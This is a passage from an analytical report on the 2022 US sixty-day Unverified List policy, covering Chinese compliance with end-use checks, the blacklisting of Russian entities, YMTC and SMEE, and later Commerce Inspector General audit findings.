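There is little direct evidence of such lobbying. In early December 2022, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, described a "change in attitude" at MOFCOM, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* (2022). He credited the October policy, but the ministry could have been responding to its companies, to the threat itself or to easier travel.

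A blocked company can also still offer BIS other proof of its bona fides, because the October rule left the procedure for the Unverified List unchanged. This is probably the best use of the second sixty days, since part (ii) of the new paragraph covers only companies on the Unverified List. A company that gets off the list before the committee votes is no longer covered by that part. However, BIS does not have to accept the proof, and the committee can still act on other grounds.

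The company is in a considerably worse position once it is on the Entity List. It can request removal, and the committee also reviews the list regularly to see whether the original grounds still apply. Since October 2022, the regulation has allowed BIS to remove a company that is no longer at "significant risk" of acting against American interests. A successful check should be strong evidence of that, but it does not guarantee removal, which still requires a unanimous committee vote.

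A company has the most reason to lobby its ministry before the committee votes. After the vote, even a complete change of policy in Beijing might not restore the company's supplies, and the ministry has less to gain by admitting the inspectors.

### Legal status in 2026

Both parts of the rule appear to be in force in late 2026. In July, the regulations still contained the sentence about circumstances outside a company's control and the paragraph on uncooperative host governments. Since 2024 the Entity List has also included addresses that present a high risk of diversion, such as one used by several listed companies, and BIS has extended the paragraph to cover them.

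The memorandum's status is less certain. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists it on its *Enforcement Policy Memoranda* web page and does not appear to have withdrawn it, but officials could stop following the timetable without announcing it.

BIS continued to use the Unverified List under the second Trump administration. In April 2025, it added 18 parties, five of them Chinese, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. All five are listed at Hong Kong addresses, but MOFCOM's control over visits applies to the mainland. The additions are therefore little evidence of whether BIS still holds Beijing to the sixty-day limit.

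Trade negotiations could also lead Washington not to carry out the threat. BIS suspended its 2025 rule on affiliates of listed companies in response to talks with China, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. BIS had to publish a formal change to its regulations to do that, but it could suspend the sixty-day timetable just by no longer proposing companies to the committee.

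## December 2022: Chinese companies cleared, Russian companies blacklisted

The sixty-day policy applied to every government, and its first deadline was December 6, 2022. China and Russia both had organizations on the Unverified List that American officers had been unable to inspect, and both governments had faced the same written threat for sixty days. Ten days after the deadline, BIS cleared 26 Chinese parties and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List. This comparison is about the closest thing to a test of the rule that exists, though China and Russia differed in many other ways.

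### Visits resume across China

*Tweak to US export control rules forces Chinese entities to cooperate* (Che) cites unnamed sources who said that BIS staff at the embassy in Beijing suddenly became busy after the October announcement, and that listed Chinese organizations began contacting American officials about checks. One source said Chinese officials had often denied or postponed earlier visits, citing COVID-19 controls or scheduling conflicts. American officials also held initial talks with Naura Technology Group, a leading maker of chipmaking equipment whose subsidiary was added to the list in October, and a BIS officer planned a trip to Wuhan.

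These contacts suggest that the companies felt the pressure, and MOFCOM evidently gave permission. A person familiar with the matter told the Reuters journalists Alper and Freifeld that some companies, including the memory chip maker YMTC, received site visits in late November.

Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, spoke at a Washington think tank on December 6, the day the deadline expired. "We are seeing better behavior," he said, and he called MOFCOM "more forthcoming", according to Export Compliance Daily. He would not say which companies his officers had visited. He warned that BIS had seen a similar change of attitude before, and that the policy's success would depend on how long this one lasted. The 2004 understanding had also begun well, before MOFCOM tightened its control over visits in 2007.

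### The count on December 16

*Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, removed 36 parties from the Unverified List. BIS had verified 27 of them, 26 in China and one in Pakistan, Engro Polymer & Chemicals. It moved the other nine, all Russian, to the Entity List because the Russian government had prevented end-use checks.

On the same day, a companion rule added 36 parties to the Entity List for other reasons, and the matching totals are a coincidence. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) appeared in both rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had verified the company and removed it from the Unverified List, but added it to the Entity List on separate grounds. BIS therefore announced a "net total of 25" Chinese removals rather than 26. YMTC was not among the 26 because it moved from one list to the other entirely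 under the companion rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

| Parties | Left the Unverified List | Joined the Entity List | On neither list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, verified | 26 | 1 (SMEE) | 25 |
| Pakistani, verified | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Russian, not checked | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Total in the Unverified List rule | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| YMTC, in the companion rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Eight of the 26 Chinese parties were universities or research institutes, such as ShanghaiTech University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Chemistry. Judging by their names, another eight were optics or laser firms, including the Hymson unit that BIS had listed in February. The remaining ten included SMEE, the Naura subsidiary, a product-testing company, a machinery maker in Guangxi and the Shanghai unit of WuXi Biologics.

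The nine parties that BIS cleared in October were all in Jiangsu or Anhui, which one officer's travel route could explain. The parties cleared in December were too widely spread for that explanation. Their names place them in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Guangxi, Hubei, Jiangsu and the northeastern city of Changchun, so MOFCOM must have been arranging visits across much of the country.

Only 11 of the 31 names that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had added on October 7 were among the 26 it removed in December. BIS had moved YMTC to the Entity List, which left 19 still unverified. Of three Wuhan organizations in the October group, BIS cleared Wuhan Juhere Photonic Tech, blacklisted YMTC and left the Wuhan Institute of Biological Products on the Unverified List.

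BIS moved none of the 19 to the Entity List that day. Where MOFCOM had held up the checks, BIS probably decided that the ministry was making progress and deserved more time. If so, MOFCOM could keep a company off the Entity List without yet allowing a check there, as long as it allowed enough checks at other companies.

### Why Russia did not yield

The nine Russian parties included the Far Eastern branch of the state port enterprise Rosmorport, a design bureau of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Fryazino, a microelectronics firm and a business security academy in Moscow. They were the first organizations added to the Entity List under the new paragraph on uncooperative host governments. The End-User Review Committee cited the "long-term (60 days or greater) prevention" of checks and required a license for every item subject to the EAR. It also set a policy of denial for license applications,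 which is stricter than a presumption of denial.

BIS acted quickly. The rule's docket number appears to carry the date December 9, three days after the deadline. Officials had probably prepared the case in advance and did not expect a last-minute invitation from Moscow.

The penalty added little to the restrictions Russia already faced. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS had imposed new license requirements on controlled goods and extended its rules to more products made abroad with American technology. It had also adopted a policy of denying license applications, with limited exceptions, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), and extended the license requirement for Russian military buyers to nearly everything subject to the EAR. Estevez said later that year that worldwide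 semiconductor exports to Russia had fallen by around 75 percent, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group.

For an ordinary civilian buyer, the December listing mainly added a license requirement for low-technology goods that other rules did not yet cover. For the new entries, BIS applied the review policy it already used for its Russia sanctions.

The Russian government seems to have had little reason to let the inspectors in. If it had done so, the company would have come off the Unverified List, but BIS would still have refused it most controlled goods because it was Russian. The government would also have had to admit American officials to a port authority or an electronics laboratory while the United States was arming Ukraine.

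The war is only part of the explanation. BIS had tightened controls on Russia during the first Trump administration, partly because Russia "has not been cooperative" in allowing checks, according to a notice quoted in *US tightens export controls for Russia, Yemen*. Russia obstructed checks even then, when it could still buy far more from the United States than it could in late 2022. It may have valued keeping inspectors out more than China did.

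### What China could still save

Chinese companies had much more American trade to protect. In the first three months of 2022, BIS approved over $23 billion in licenses for Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023). A license does not prove that a sale took place, but the figure also excludes trade with Chinese companies that were not on the list. On December 6, Estevez said he was allowing China to build a commercial airplane with American technology, including engines from GE.

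The same licensing figure shows that the Entity List did not always cut a Chinese company off. A large company with patient suppliers might hope for licenses, so the threat was a little weaker than it looked. But the license requirement alone could drive suppliers away from a small optics company without much of a legal department.

The losses also seem to have mattered to the officials who controlled access. Axelrod later said that the Chinese government "does not want their companies on our lists" and gets "very upset" when they go on, according to South China Morning Post's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). Ownership alone does not explain why this worked in China but not in Russia, since Rosmorport belongs to the same Russian state that was refusing the checks. The Russian government had little reason to care about another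 American restriction.

Carrying out Washington's threat would cost American firms more sales in China than in Russia. But the chip controls of October 7 were already costing them a good deal of Chinese business, so MOFCOM had reason to think Washington might accept further losses. The Russian listings are weaker evidence of resolve than BIS made them out to be. Axelrod presented them as proof of "real consequences" for governments that persist, and they did show that the committee would use its new power. American exporters had little left to lose in Russia, however, so MOFCOM could not tell from the listings whether BIS would do the same to a major Chinese customer over a blocked visit. MOFCOM had also begun arranging visits before the committee listed the Russian companies.

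China also had an incentive to comply, because BIS would remove verified companies from the Unverified List. BIS did this faster than it had in the summer, when the first WuXi Biologics unit waited more than three months between its inspection and its removal. If the officer visited Juhere on the November trip to Wuhan, which seems likely, that company waited only a few weeks. But the December rule also stated that BIS could still add a removed company to the Entity List later, and it added SMEE less than a day after removing it from the Unverified List.

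According to Xinhua's *China opposes US placing 36 Chinese entities on export controls 'entity list'* (2022), MOFCOM's spokesperson welcomed the 25 removals as evidence that the two sides could address specific concerns through communication and mutual respect, but objected to the 36 new Entity List entries. MOFCOM could present its compliance as cooperation rather than as giving in to a threat because the policy named no country and required only visits to particular companies.

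### How much the deadline explains

Axelrod said in December that the policy was "yielding results". The following August, the Bureau of Industry and Security went further, writing in *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) that the policy "led directly" to the scheduling of checks in China. In January 2024 Kevin Kurland, another enforcement official, repeated Axelrod's claim that no checks had taken place in China for more than two years before the policy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

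That claim overlooks the June 2022 visit to WuXi Biologics. The 2023 announcement makes a narrower claim, that requests had met "lengthy scheduling delays". The pace after October 7 is therefore best compared with the slow resumption of checks in summer 2022. BIS cleared nine Chinese parties in the roughly fifteen weeks between the June visit and October 7, then 26 in the next ten weeks, compared with about six had it continued at the earlier pace.

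Those twenty or so extra removals are the best evidence that the policy worked, but the count is rough. It is based on the dates BIS removed parties, and a few of the December group may have been inspected before October. Inspections might also have sped up without the policy as officers caught up with old requests. WuXi Biologics (2022) announced the removal of its Shanghai unit on December 15. In June, before the sixty-day deadline existed, it had told investors it expected removal by the end of the year.

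China's reopening, the most obvious rival explanation, came too late to account for these checks. China dropped most of its zero-COVID rules on December 7, and BIS seems to have finished its rule by December 9, so most of the checks must have taken place while the restrictions were still in force. The South China Morning Post placed WuXi Biologics' removal in late 2022 "immediately after" China lifted many of its restrictions, but that was after most of the checks. Axelrod said in 2024 that the lockdowns had made checks difficult for both sides, though he credited the threat of listing with getting them "unstuck". Shorter quarantines in November may also have helped.

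Comparing China with Russia gives only weak evidence of the rule's effect, because two governments are a tiny sample and these two differed in their trade with the United States, their relations with Washington and their past record on checks. Russia's refusal shows that a deadline and a penalty are not enough by themselves, but it doesn't show what MOFCOM would have done without them. Comparing China before and after October 7 is better evidence of that, and it suggests a real effect of uncertain size.

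MOFCOM may also have offered the easy cases first. It decided which visits to schedule, and a university chemistry department or a lens maker probably has less to hide than a military supplier. The 26 removals are therefore not evidence that it would allow checks at every site BIS named. But it did allow checks at some sensitive companies. BIS verified SMEE and the Naura subsidiary, and officers reportedly visited YMTC.

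In November, Nazak Nikakhtar, the former acting head of BIS, expected many of the listed Chinese companies not to take part in a check that met American standards, and more and more of them to end up on the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New UVL Policies Could Lead to More Entity Listings* (2022). Her forecast about the Entity List looked wrong at the first deadline, when BIS added no Chinese company for a blocked check. The removals did much less to answer her doubts about the quality of the checks, because BIS said it was satisfied with the 26 parties but did not disclose how long its officers had spent at each site or what they had asked to see.

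## Two Chinese chip companies blacklisted while Beijing was cooperating

On December 16, 2022, BIS moved only two Chinese companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). BIS had verified SMEE, and BIS officers had reportedly visited YMTC. The 19 Chinese parties from the October group that BIS had still not cleared stayed on the Unverified List. MOFCOM could therefore question what it had gained by letting inspectors into China's most prominent chip companies.

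### The case against YMTC

YMTC, founded in Wuhan in 2016, is China's largest maker of flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers even when the power is off. In July 2021, well before the sixty-day rule existed, U.S. Senator Bill Hagerty and Representative Michael McCaul asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to consider adding YMTC to the Entity List, according to *Hagerty, McCaul Urge Raimondo to Include the CCP's YMTC* (2021), from Hagerty's office.

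The more specific allegation came in 2022, when TechInsights, a Canadian consultancy that analyzes the components inside consumer electronics, sent the Commerce Department a report saying that YMTC had supplied chips to Huawei, according to Asia Financial. The telecommunications company was already on the Entity List. A sale between two Chinese companies can still break American law, because the EAR cover some foreign chips made with American technology when they are bound for Huawei. But the department would have to conclude that YMTC knew where its chips were going, which is hard to establish for standard chips that anyone can buy.

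*US to probe claims that top Chinese chipmaker violated ban on Huawei* (Sevastopulo, 2022) quotes an unnamed American official who thought that YMTC had probably broken the rule but that punishing it would be a "political call". The official expected that, without pressure from Congress, the department would look into the matter "for a very long time".

The pressure came from Congress, where seven senators from both parties, including the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, asked Raimondo on July 28, 2022 to put YMTC on the Entity List. In their letter, published by Senator Rubio's office (2022), they repeated the Huawei allegation and added that YMTC's parent company supplied the Chinese military. They also objected to YMTC as a competitor, writing that it had received at least $24 billion in subsidies and that its overproduction could wipe out more than $100 billion of the industry's revenue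 by 2026.

Apple planned to buy memory chips from YMTC for iPhones sold in China and might eventually have bought up to 40 percent of the memory chips for all iPhones from the company, according to MacRumors' *Apple Freezes Plan to Buy Memory Chips From China's YMTC* (2022). Apple froze the plan after BIS put YMTC on the Unverified List on October 7. The list governs what Americans send to a company, not what they buy from it, so this listing, like others, did more damage than its terms required, although the broad chip controls issued the same day may also have influenced Apple.

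BusinessLIVE (2022) reported that YMTC was still under investigation over Huawei when BIS put it on the Unverified List, and that the Biden administration had called the company a "direct threat" to American chip companies. An end-use check could resolve only a small part of these concerns.

| Concern about YMTC | Who raised it | Could a factory visit settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| American machines might not be where YMTC declared | BIS | Largely, given enough time on site |
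| YMTC's chips might reach blacklisted companies such as Huawei | TechInsights, the senators | Partly, if YMTC opened its sales records, but resellers could still pass chips on |
| Its parent company supplies the military | The senators | No |
| Subsidized output could drive out American rivals | The senators, the Biden administration | No |

### What is known of the visit

Two weeks after its listing, YMTC stressed in a statement that it had always obeyed the law "across the globe". Cao and Pan report in *YMTC sends message of compliance* that it also denied having met with the Chinese government about the American restrictions. If that was true, YMTC would still have to talk to the government eventually, because no American officer could inspect the factory until MOFCOM agreed.

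In mid-November, Axelrod warned that BIS could blacklist YMTC and the other companies on the Unverified List from December 6 if it had not completed checks on them, according to Freifeld's *YMTC could be added to U.S. trade blacklist next month* (2022). The site visit that Reuters reported followed in late November. Apparently to keep YMTC and others off the Entity List, MOFCOM was helping companies through the checks, which involved disclosures about their products and operations (Bloomberg's *Chipmaker Yangtze Memory Among 30-Plus Firms on US Trade Restrictions List* (2022)).

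No official has publicly confirmed the visit. It probably took place, but the result is unknown.

YMTC had probably not passed its check when BIS issued the December rules. BIS took it off the Unverified List only because it does not keep a company on that list and the Entity List at once. The 26 Chinese parties BIS had verified included SMEE, which it was blacklisting at the same time, but not YMTC. If YMTC had passed, BIS would presumably have included it too. The officers may have seen too little or disliked what they saw, or BIS may not have finished its review.

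### The official grounds

The End-User Review Committee added YMTC, its Japanese subsidiary and Hefei Core Storage Electronic to the Entity List because of a risk that items would be diverted to companies already on it, including Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) that it listed YMTC for reasons "not related to the prevention of an end-use check". YMTC's suppliers needed a license for every item subject to the EAR, and applications faced a presumption of denial.

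The committee found a "significant risk" of a violation by YMTC rather than accusing it of a completed one, so it did not have to prove what YMTC knew about its customers. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the risk as diversion of items "produced by these entities". So the concern was about chips leaving the factory, while an end-use check mainly covers American goods that have entered it.

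BIS ruled out a blocked check as the reason for the listing, but its wording leaves open the possibility that its officers learned something during a check that went ahead. No public evidence shows that they learned anything damaging, and the visit probably did not start the case, because BIS seems to have finished both December rules by December 9, two weeks or less after the reported visit, and the Huawei investigation was months old by then.

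Politics probably mattered too. *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* (Alper, 2022) quotes Schumer's view that the administration had to stop YMTC from gaining "even an inch of a military or economic advantage". Congress was also finishing a law to bar the government from buying products containing YMTC's chips. This fits the official's forecast in the spring that the case would move only if Congress pushed, though the department may also have found better evidence by then.

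### SMEE, verified and blacklisted on the same day

SMEE makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It was China's only lithography company, according to Alper, and had been on the Unverified List since February 2022.

The rule removing SMEE from the Unverified List and the rule blacklisting it took effect on the same day. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the committee blacklisted SMEE because it had acquired or tried to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernization. BIS knew about both actions, because its blacklisting notice mentioned SMEE's removal from the Unverified List.

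These findings are hard to reconcile, because a company that obtains American goods for the military would seem to be an unreliable buyer. Most likely, the officers checked particular shipments and found them in order, while the committee had information about other purchases. But BIS named no purchase and no military customer, so outsiders cannot tell whether the check covered only some shipments or was not thorough.

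SMEE is therefore a cleaner test of the rule than YMTC, although YMTC drew more attention. In SMEE's case, BIS itself confirmed that the Chinese government had allowed a check, that the check had succeeded, and that it was adding the company to the Entity List anyway.

### AI chip companies listed without a check

The committee also added 21 organizations that BIS described as major developers, makers and sellers of AI chips. Ten carry the name of Cambricon, a chip designer that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The rest include the academy's Institute of Computing Technology and units of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned conglomerate. BIS wrote that all 21 belonged to, or had close ties to, government organizations that support the Chinese military.

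None of the 21 came from the Unverified List. The committee directly imposed restrictions that were stricter than YMTC's and also covered some foreign-made products. Cambricon's shares fell 6 percent when trading opened the next day. Neither Cambricon nor MOFCOM could have prevented the listing by inviting inspectors, because the committee's case did not depend on a missing end-use check.

### Whether a check still buys anything

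Axelrod warned in November that a company might go on the Entity List if BIS could not complete a check. The warning did not cover companies whose checks BIS completed, but it was easy to read as a promise that they would stay off the list. After reports that Beijing had allowed an inspection of YMTC, Shilov concluded in *China Relents, Lets U.S. Export Control Inspect 3D NAND Maker YMTC* that the company would not be blacklisted, at least for the time being. BIS blacklisted YMTC in mid-December.

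A ministry deciding whether to admit inspectors should care about how much a visit lowers the risk to the company. Suppose MOFCOM thinks a company has a 50 percent chance of going on the Entity List if the ministry blocks the check and a 5 percent chance if it allows it. A visit then removes nine-tenths of the risk. If Washington will probably blacklist the company regardless, so that the chances are 90 and 80 percent, a visit removes only a ninth of the risk, and American officials also get to see the factory. (The numbers are invented, but the comparison is the one that matters.)

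The second situation is most likely with the companies Beijing values most. China had spent heavily on YMTC to build its own memory-chip industry, and the senators wanted YMTC blacklisted partly because that spending was working. The threat of blacklisting such a company should give MOFCOM its strongest reason to cooperate, but this is also when Washington is least willing to promise that cooperation will keep the company off the blacklist.

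BIS can reasonably reply that it never promised that passing a check would protect a company from other charges. A check concerns particular goods, and the regulations treat the Entity List as a separate matter. If passing a check gave that protection, YMTC could sell to Huawei for years and then avoid the Entity List by showing an inspector some properly installed machines. MOFCOM also could not have been very surprised by YMTC's listing, given the public investigation and the senators' letter. And 25 other Chinese parties came off the Unverified List without going on the Entity List. One was the Naura subsidiary, so a visit could help even a company connected to a strategically important industry.

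BIS therefore didn't break its word, but MOFCOM might still doubt it the next time, because the ministry cannot see the committee's files and has to judge from results. BIS could have made the distinction clearer by blacklisting YMTC before asking to inspect it, if the investigation had been ready. It could hardly have promised MOFCOM more, because an assurance from BIS alone would not have been worth much while Congress was scrutinizing the checks. In a November letter to Raimondo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) demanded the findings of each check in China and asked whether the Departments of Defense, State and Energy had "affirmatively concurred" with them.

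Later events favor BIS's side of the argument. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the first year of the policy, according to Export Compliance Daily. Some came before the December listings, but MOFCOM clearly kept allowing checks afterwards. In September 2024, Axelrod was still praising Chinese cooperation, the South China Morning Post reported. MOFCOM could have stopped answering requests again if it had concluded that allowing visits gained it nothing.

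MOFCOM seems instead to have treated YMTC and SMEE as exceptions. That would be sensible, because most companies that BIS wants to check are not national champions that seven senators have written letters about. For a lens maker or a university laboratory, a successful visit still removed most of the danger. The total number of checks is much weaker evidence about companies as important as YMTC, because it does not show whether MOFCOM kept admitting inspectors to them or how much the inspectors were allowed to see. The assurance problem therefore probably did little harm to routine checks, but it could still be serious at the few sites where an inspection would matter most.

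### How YMTC has fared

The Entity List hurt YMTC less than it might have, because the October 7 chip controls had already disrupted its supply of American equipment. Four leading American makers of chipmaking equipment had stopped working with the company before December, according to Shilov. By September 2024 YMTC was using tools from Naura and other Chinese companies for more of its production steps, but it still relied on key machines from the Dutch company ASML and the American company Lam Research (TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024)). In December 2025 it sued the Defense Department over a separate designation as a Chinese military company, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Flash Memory Maker YMTC Sues US Defense Department Over Military Designation* (2025).

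YMTC has done very well since. Its parent company earned 33.4 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice its profit for all of 2025, according to a Korean news report by 황 (2026), *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진*. In the second quarter, YMTC shipped 14 percent of the world's flash memory and moved into third place, behind Samsung and SK Hynix. That August, it passed a regulatory review for a stock market listing (China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026)), and its parent applied to raise 33 billion yuan in Shanghai.

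Much of the profit came from a storage shortage caused by spending on AI data centers. YMTC's average selling price in the first quarter was 173 percent above its 2025 average. The company might have grown even faster with free access to American tools and Apple as a customer. But MOFCOM can now see that a company with enough state money and a large home market can survive the Entity List for years. That makes the threat less frightening for companies like YMTC than it was in 2022, though a small importer of American lasers doesn't have the same support.

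## Checks in China since 2023: numbers and audit findings

MOFCOM kept admitting American inspectors after the first deadline passed in December 2022. At the end of May 2023, Matthew Axelrod told the Senate Banking Committee that BIS had completed more than 90 end-use checks in China in seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily. *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* (2024) gives a total of over 130 for the policy's first year. Both officials rounded, but their figures suggest the pace fell from about 13 checks a month to eight or nine.

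### Two official counts

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published a longer series in its June 2026 audit of checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong. The series counts only post-shipment verifications. The last column divides exports by verifications.

| Fiscal year | Verifications | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1,565,597 | 18,600 |
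| 2021 | 84 | 2,067,020 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2,023,405 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1,907,162 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1,786,369 | 10,300 |

The auditors counted 238 verifications in fiscal year 2023, which began on October 1, 2022, but Kurland counted only a little over 130 checks in almost the same twelve months.

Hong Kong probably accounts for much of the gap. The auditors include it, while Kurland was presumably counting only the mainland, where checks required MOFCOM's consent. BIS has an officer in Hong Kong who does not need MOFCOM's permission. This also explains why the table shows 84 verifications in fiscal year 2021, when, according to BIS, China was not allowing any checks.

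The auditors also counted verifications that BIS had approved, whether or not anyone had carried them out, while Kurland counted completed checks. The auditors' table leaves out pre-license checks, which should make their total smaller than Kurland's, but probably not by much. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks BIS completed worldwide in fiscal year 2025 were pre-license checks, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

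The table is therefore a poor measure of MOFCOM's cooperation. On the mainland, completed checks rose from a handful in the summer of 2022 to more than 130 in the following year, a steeper increase than the table shows. Some of the increase in the table may have come from Hong Kong and had nothing to do with MOFCOM. BIS was looking for goods diverted to Russia through trading hubs, and its Russia-related checks rose from 174 to 502 between fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

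### Other reasons for the rise

China dropped most of its pandemic controls in December 2022, so officers could travel fairly freely for most of fiscal year 2023. That alone would have raised the number of checks. The auditors' table starts in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic, so it has no ordinary year against which to measure the increase. The evidence that the sixty-day policy increased checks is strongest for its first ten weeks, when the controls were still in place. After that, MOFCOM's fear of new listings and the end of quarantine would each have produced much the same numbers, so their effects are hard to separate.

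A backlog of old requests could also have raised the count and would explain why the monthly pace later fell. This explanation fits Kurland's figure better than the auditors', because the auditors selected verifications by the date BIS approved them. A 2021 request carried out in 2023 should not add to their 2023 total unless BIS opened a new file for it. BIS seems to have requested many more checks in 2023 as well as completing old ones. Officials have little reason to file requests they expect MOFCOM to ignore, so the increase may partly reflect their confidence that it would now answer.

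In fiscal year 2024, verifications fell by 27 percent, to 174. That was still more than twice the total in any of the three years before the policy took effect, which suggests that access lasted until at least September 2024.

There is much less public evidence after that. BIS's annual report for fiscal year 2025 describes enforcement in some detail, but it gives a single combined figure for end-use checks in 73 countries. In April 2025, BIS cleared PNC Systems (Jiangsu), which is in mainland China, judging by its name. This is a small sign of continued access, but BIS did not give the date of the check.

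### One export in 8,000

BIS approved one verification for about every 8,000 exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2023, the highest rate in the table.

BIS objects to this kind of comparison. Replying to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's May 2026 audit of Russia-related checks, it argued that the vast majority of American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm goods, are not risky enough to inspect. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the EAR, which cover many ordinary goods, although most need no license. The second is right, since goods such as soybeans don't need an officer's inspection. An officer who visits a factory to check one machine may also learn about others there, so BIS covers a larger share of risky buyers than of shipments.

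How much larger the chance is depends on how well BIS chooses which shipments to check. Suppose a smuggler sends ten shipments to a front company. If BIS chose at random, it would have about a 1 in 800 chance of checking at least one of them. If its analysts were 100 times more likely to choose one of these shipments than an average one, a made-up figure for illustration, the chance would be about 12 percent. A 12 percent chance might worry an established manufacturer with a lot to lose, but probably not a smuggler who can register another front company next month.

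BIS seems to choose which buyers to check better than it would at random. About a quarter of its checks end in an unfavorable or unverified rating, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), and visits to randomly chosen buyers would presumably turn up fewer problems. BIS made a similar argument to the auditors about its Russia-related checks, almost 20 percent of which were not favorable.

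But the May audit found that specialists selected checks rather haphazardly. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who do this work, and most did not know about or use BIS's annual targeting strategy. One searched the past 12 months of transactions, while another went back as far as five years. None prepared a risk assessment for their region. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

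### What the auditors found in the China files

For the June audit, the auditors obtained records from BIS's case system for all 642 verifications in the table. They checked whether BIS had completed each one on time and whether it had taken the required next steps when the result was bad. They also interviewed a specialist and supervisors about the files still open. Their work ran from July 2024 to February 2026.

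The auditors found 99 verifications still open, about 15 percent of the total. Officers had never conducted 23 of these. The goods involved were worth $1.75 million, including two shipments together worth $664,000. The auditors removed the descriptions from the public version of the report at BIS's request, so readers cannot tell whether BIS had lost track of advanced electronics or much more ordinary goods.

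The auditors blamed these failures on poor supervision at BIS, and the public version of their report does not mention any refusal by Beijing. Their first recommendation is that supervisors confirm that specialists have told officers to carry out the checks. Some of the 23 requests may therefore never have left Washington, in which case MOFCOM could not have blocked them.

Officers had carried out most of the other 76 checks, but the specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. BIS's guidance allows ten days for this when the result is favorable and five when it is not. Half of the 76 files had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years.

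Some of the delays let companies escape the consequences of a bad result. In five cases, specialists had not opened the investigative lead that should have followed, and in 13 they had not put the Chinese party on BIS's internal watch list. This is arguably the worst finding in the audit, because BIS had already checked these buyers and found reason for concern, but had not warned its own licensing staff.

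After the auditors pointed out the omissions, BIS added the parties in the 13 cases to the watch list or opened leads on them. It also entered internal warnings about the buyers nobody had visited.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, accepted both of the audit's recommendations in May 2026 but objected to its conclusion that BIS had not done enough to enforce export controls for China. He wrote that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement and that the current administration was fixing "the last administration's weaknesses". The auditors replied that the checks are BIS's main way of verifying that buyers have not diverted exported goods.

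Kessler's first point is fair, since BIS also investigates smugglers and stops shipments at the border. His second is only partly fair, because most of the five years fell under President Biden but almost sixteen months fell under the first Trump administration. BIS also told the auditors that it had no plans to add automatic reminders to the case system, because it intends to overhaul its technology.

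### What happens after a failed check

The May audit of Russia-related checks shows that failed checks seldom led to a place on the Unverified List. In fiscal year 2022, BIS rated 29 of these checks unverified and listed none of the companies. The next year, 65 such checks led to 8 listings. Specialists told the auditors that they themselves should have nominated the parties for listing in 19 of the cases.

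BIS did little better with the watch list, which is compulsory. Specialists had left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off it and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One addition came 706 days after BIS had closed the check. BIS blamed the workload at the height of the new sanctions on Russia. This is plausible, since the same staff had to find targets for hundreds of additional checks.

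Of the 157 checks that the auditors examined closely, 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the case system. For seven, the specialists could not find any supporting documents, not even the officer's trip report. If BIS wanted to propose a company from one of these checks for the Entity List, it would struggle to show the committee the "specific and articulable facts" that the regulation requires.

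The auditors also asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, saying that an arbitrary target would encourage officers to rush and that the right number depends on changing priorities and on the access officers can get. The auditors pointed out that BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks. BIS's concern about rushing is still reasonable, because a target for China would reward officers for accepting any visit MOFCOM offered, however short.

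### Changes to the Unverified List

When BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the list in October 2022, it did not identify which of them were there because of their government. Kurland's testimony helps settle this. He wrote that BIS had added 63 parties "in 2023", including 31 in China "for failure to schedule timely end-use checks". He evidently meant the fiscal year, since BIS added 31 parties in October 2022 and another 32 in March 2023, for a total of 63, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 32 Entities Added to Unverified List*. By Kurland's account, MOFCOM's delays were the reason for the whole October group.

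The March group included 14 Chinese parties. Kurland did not attribute their listings to MOFCOM, so BIS may have had trouble with the companies themselves.

In the largest removal, in August 2023, BIS took 33 parties off the list, 27 of them Chinese, days before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo traveled to Beijing. BIS decides when to publish removals and could easily have saved genuine results for her visit, so the convenient timing does not mean the checks were a formality.

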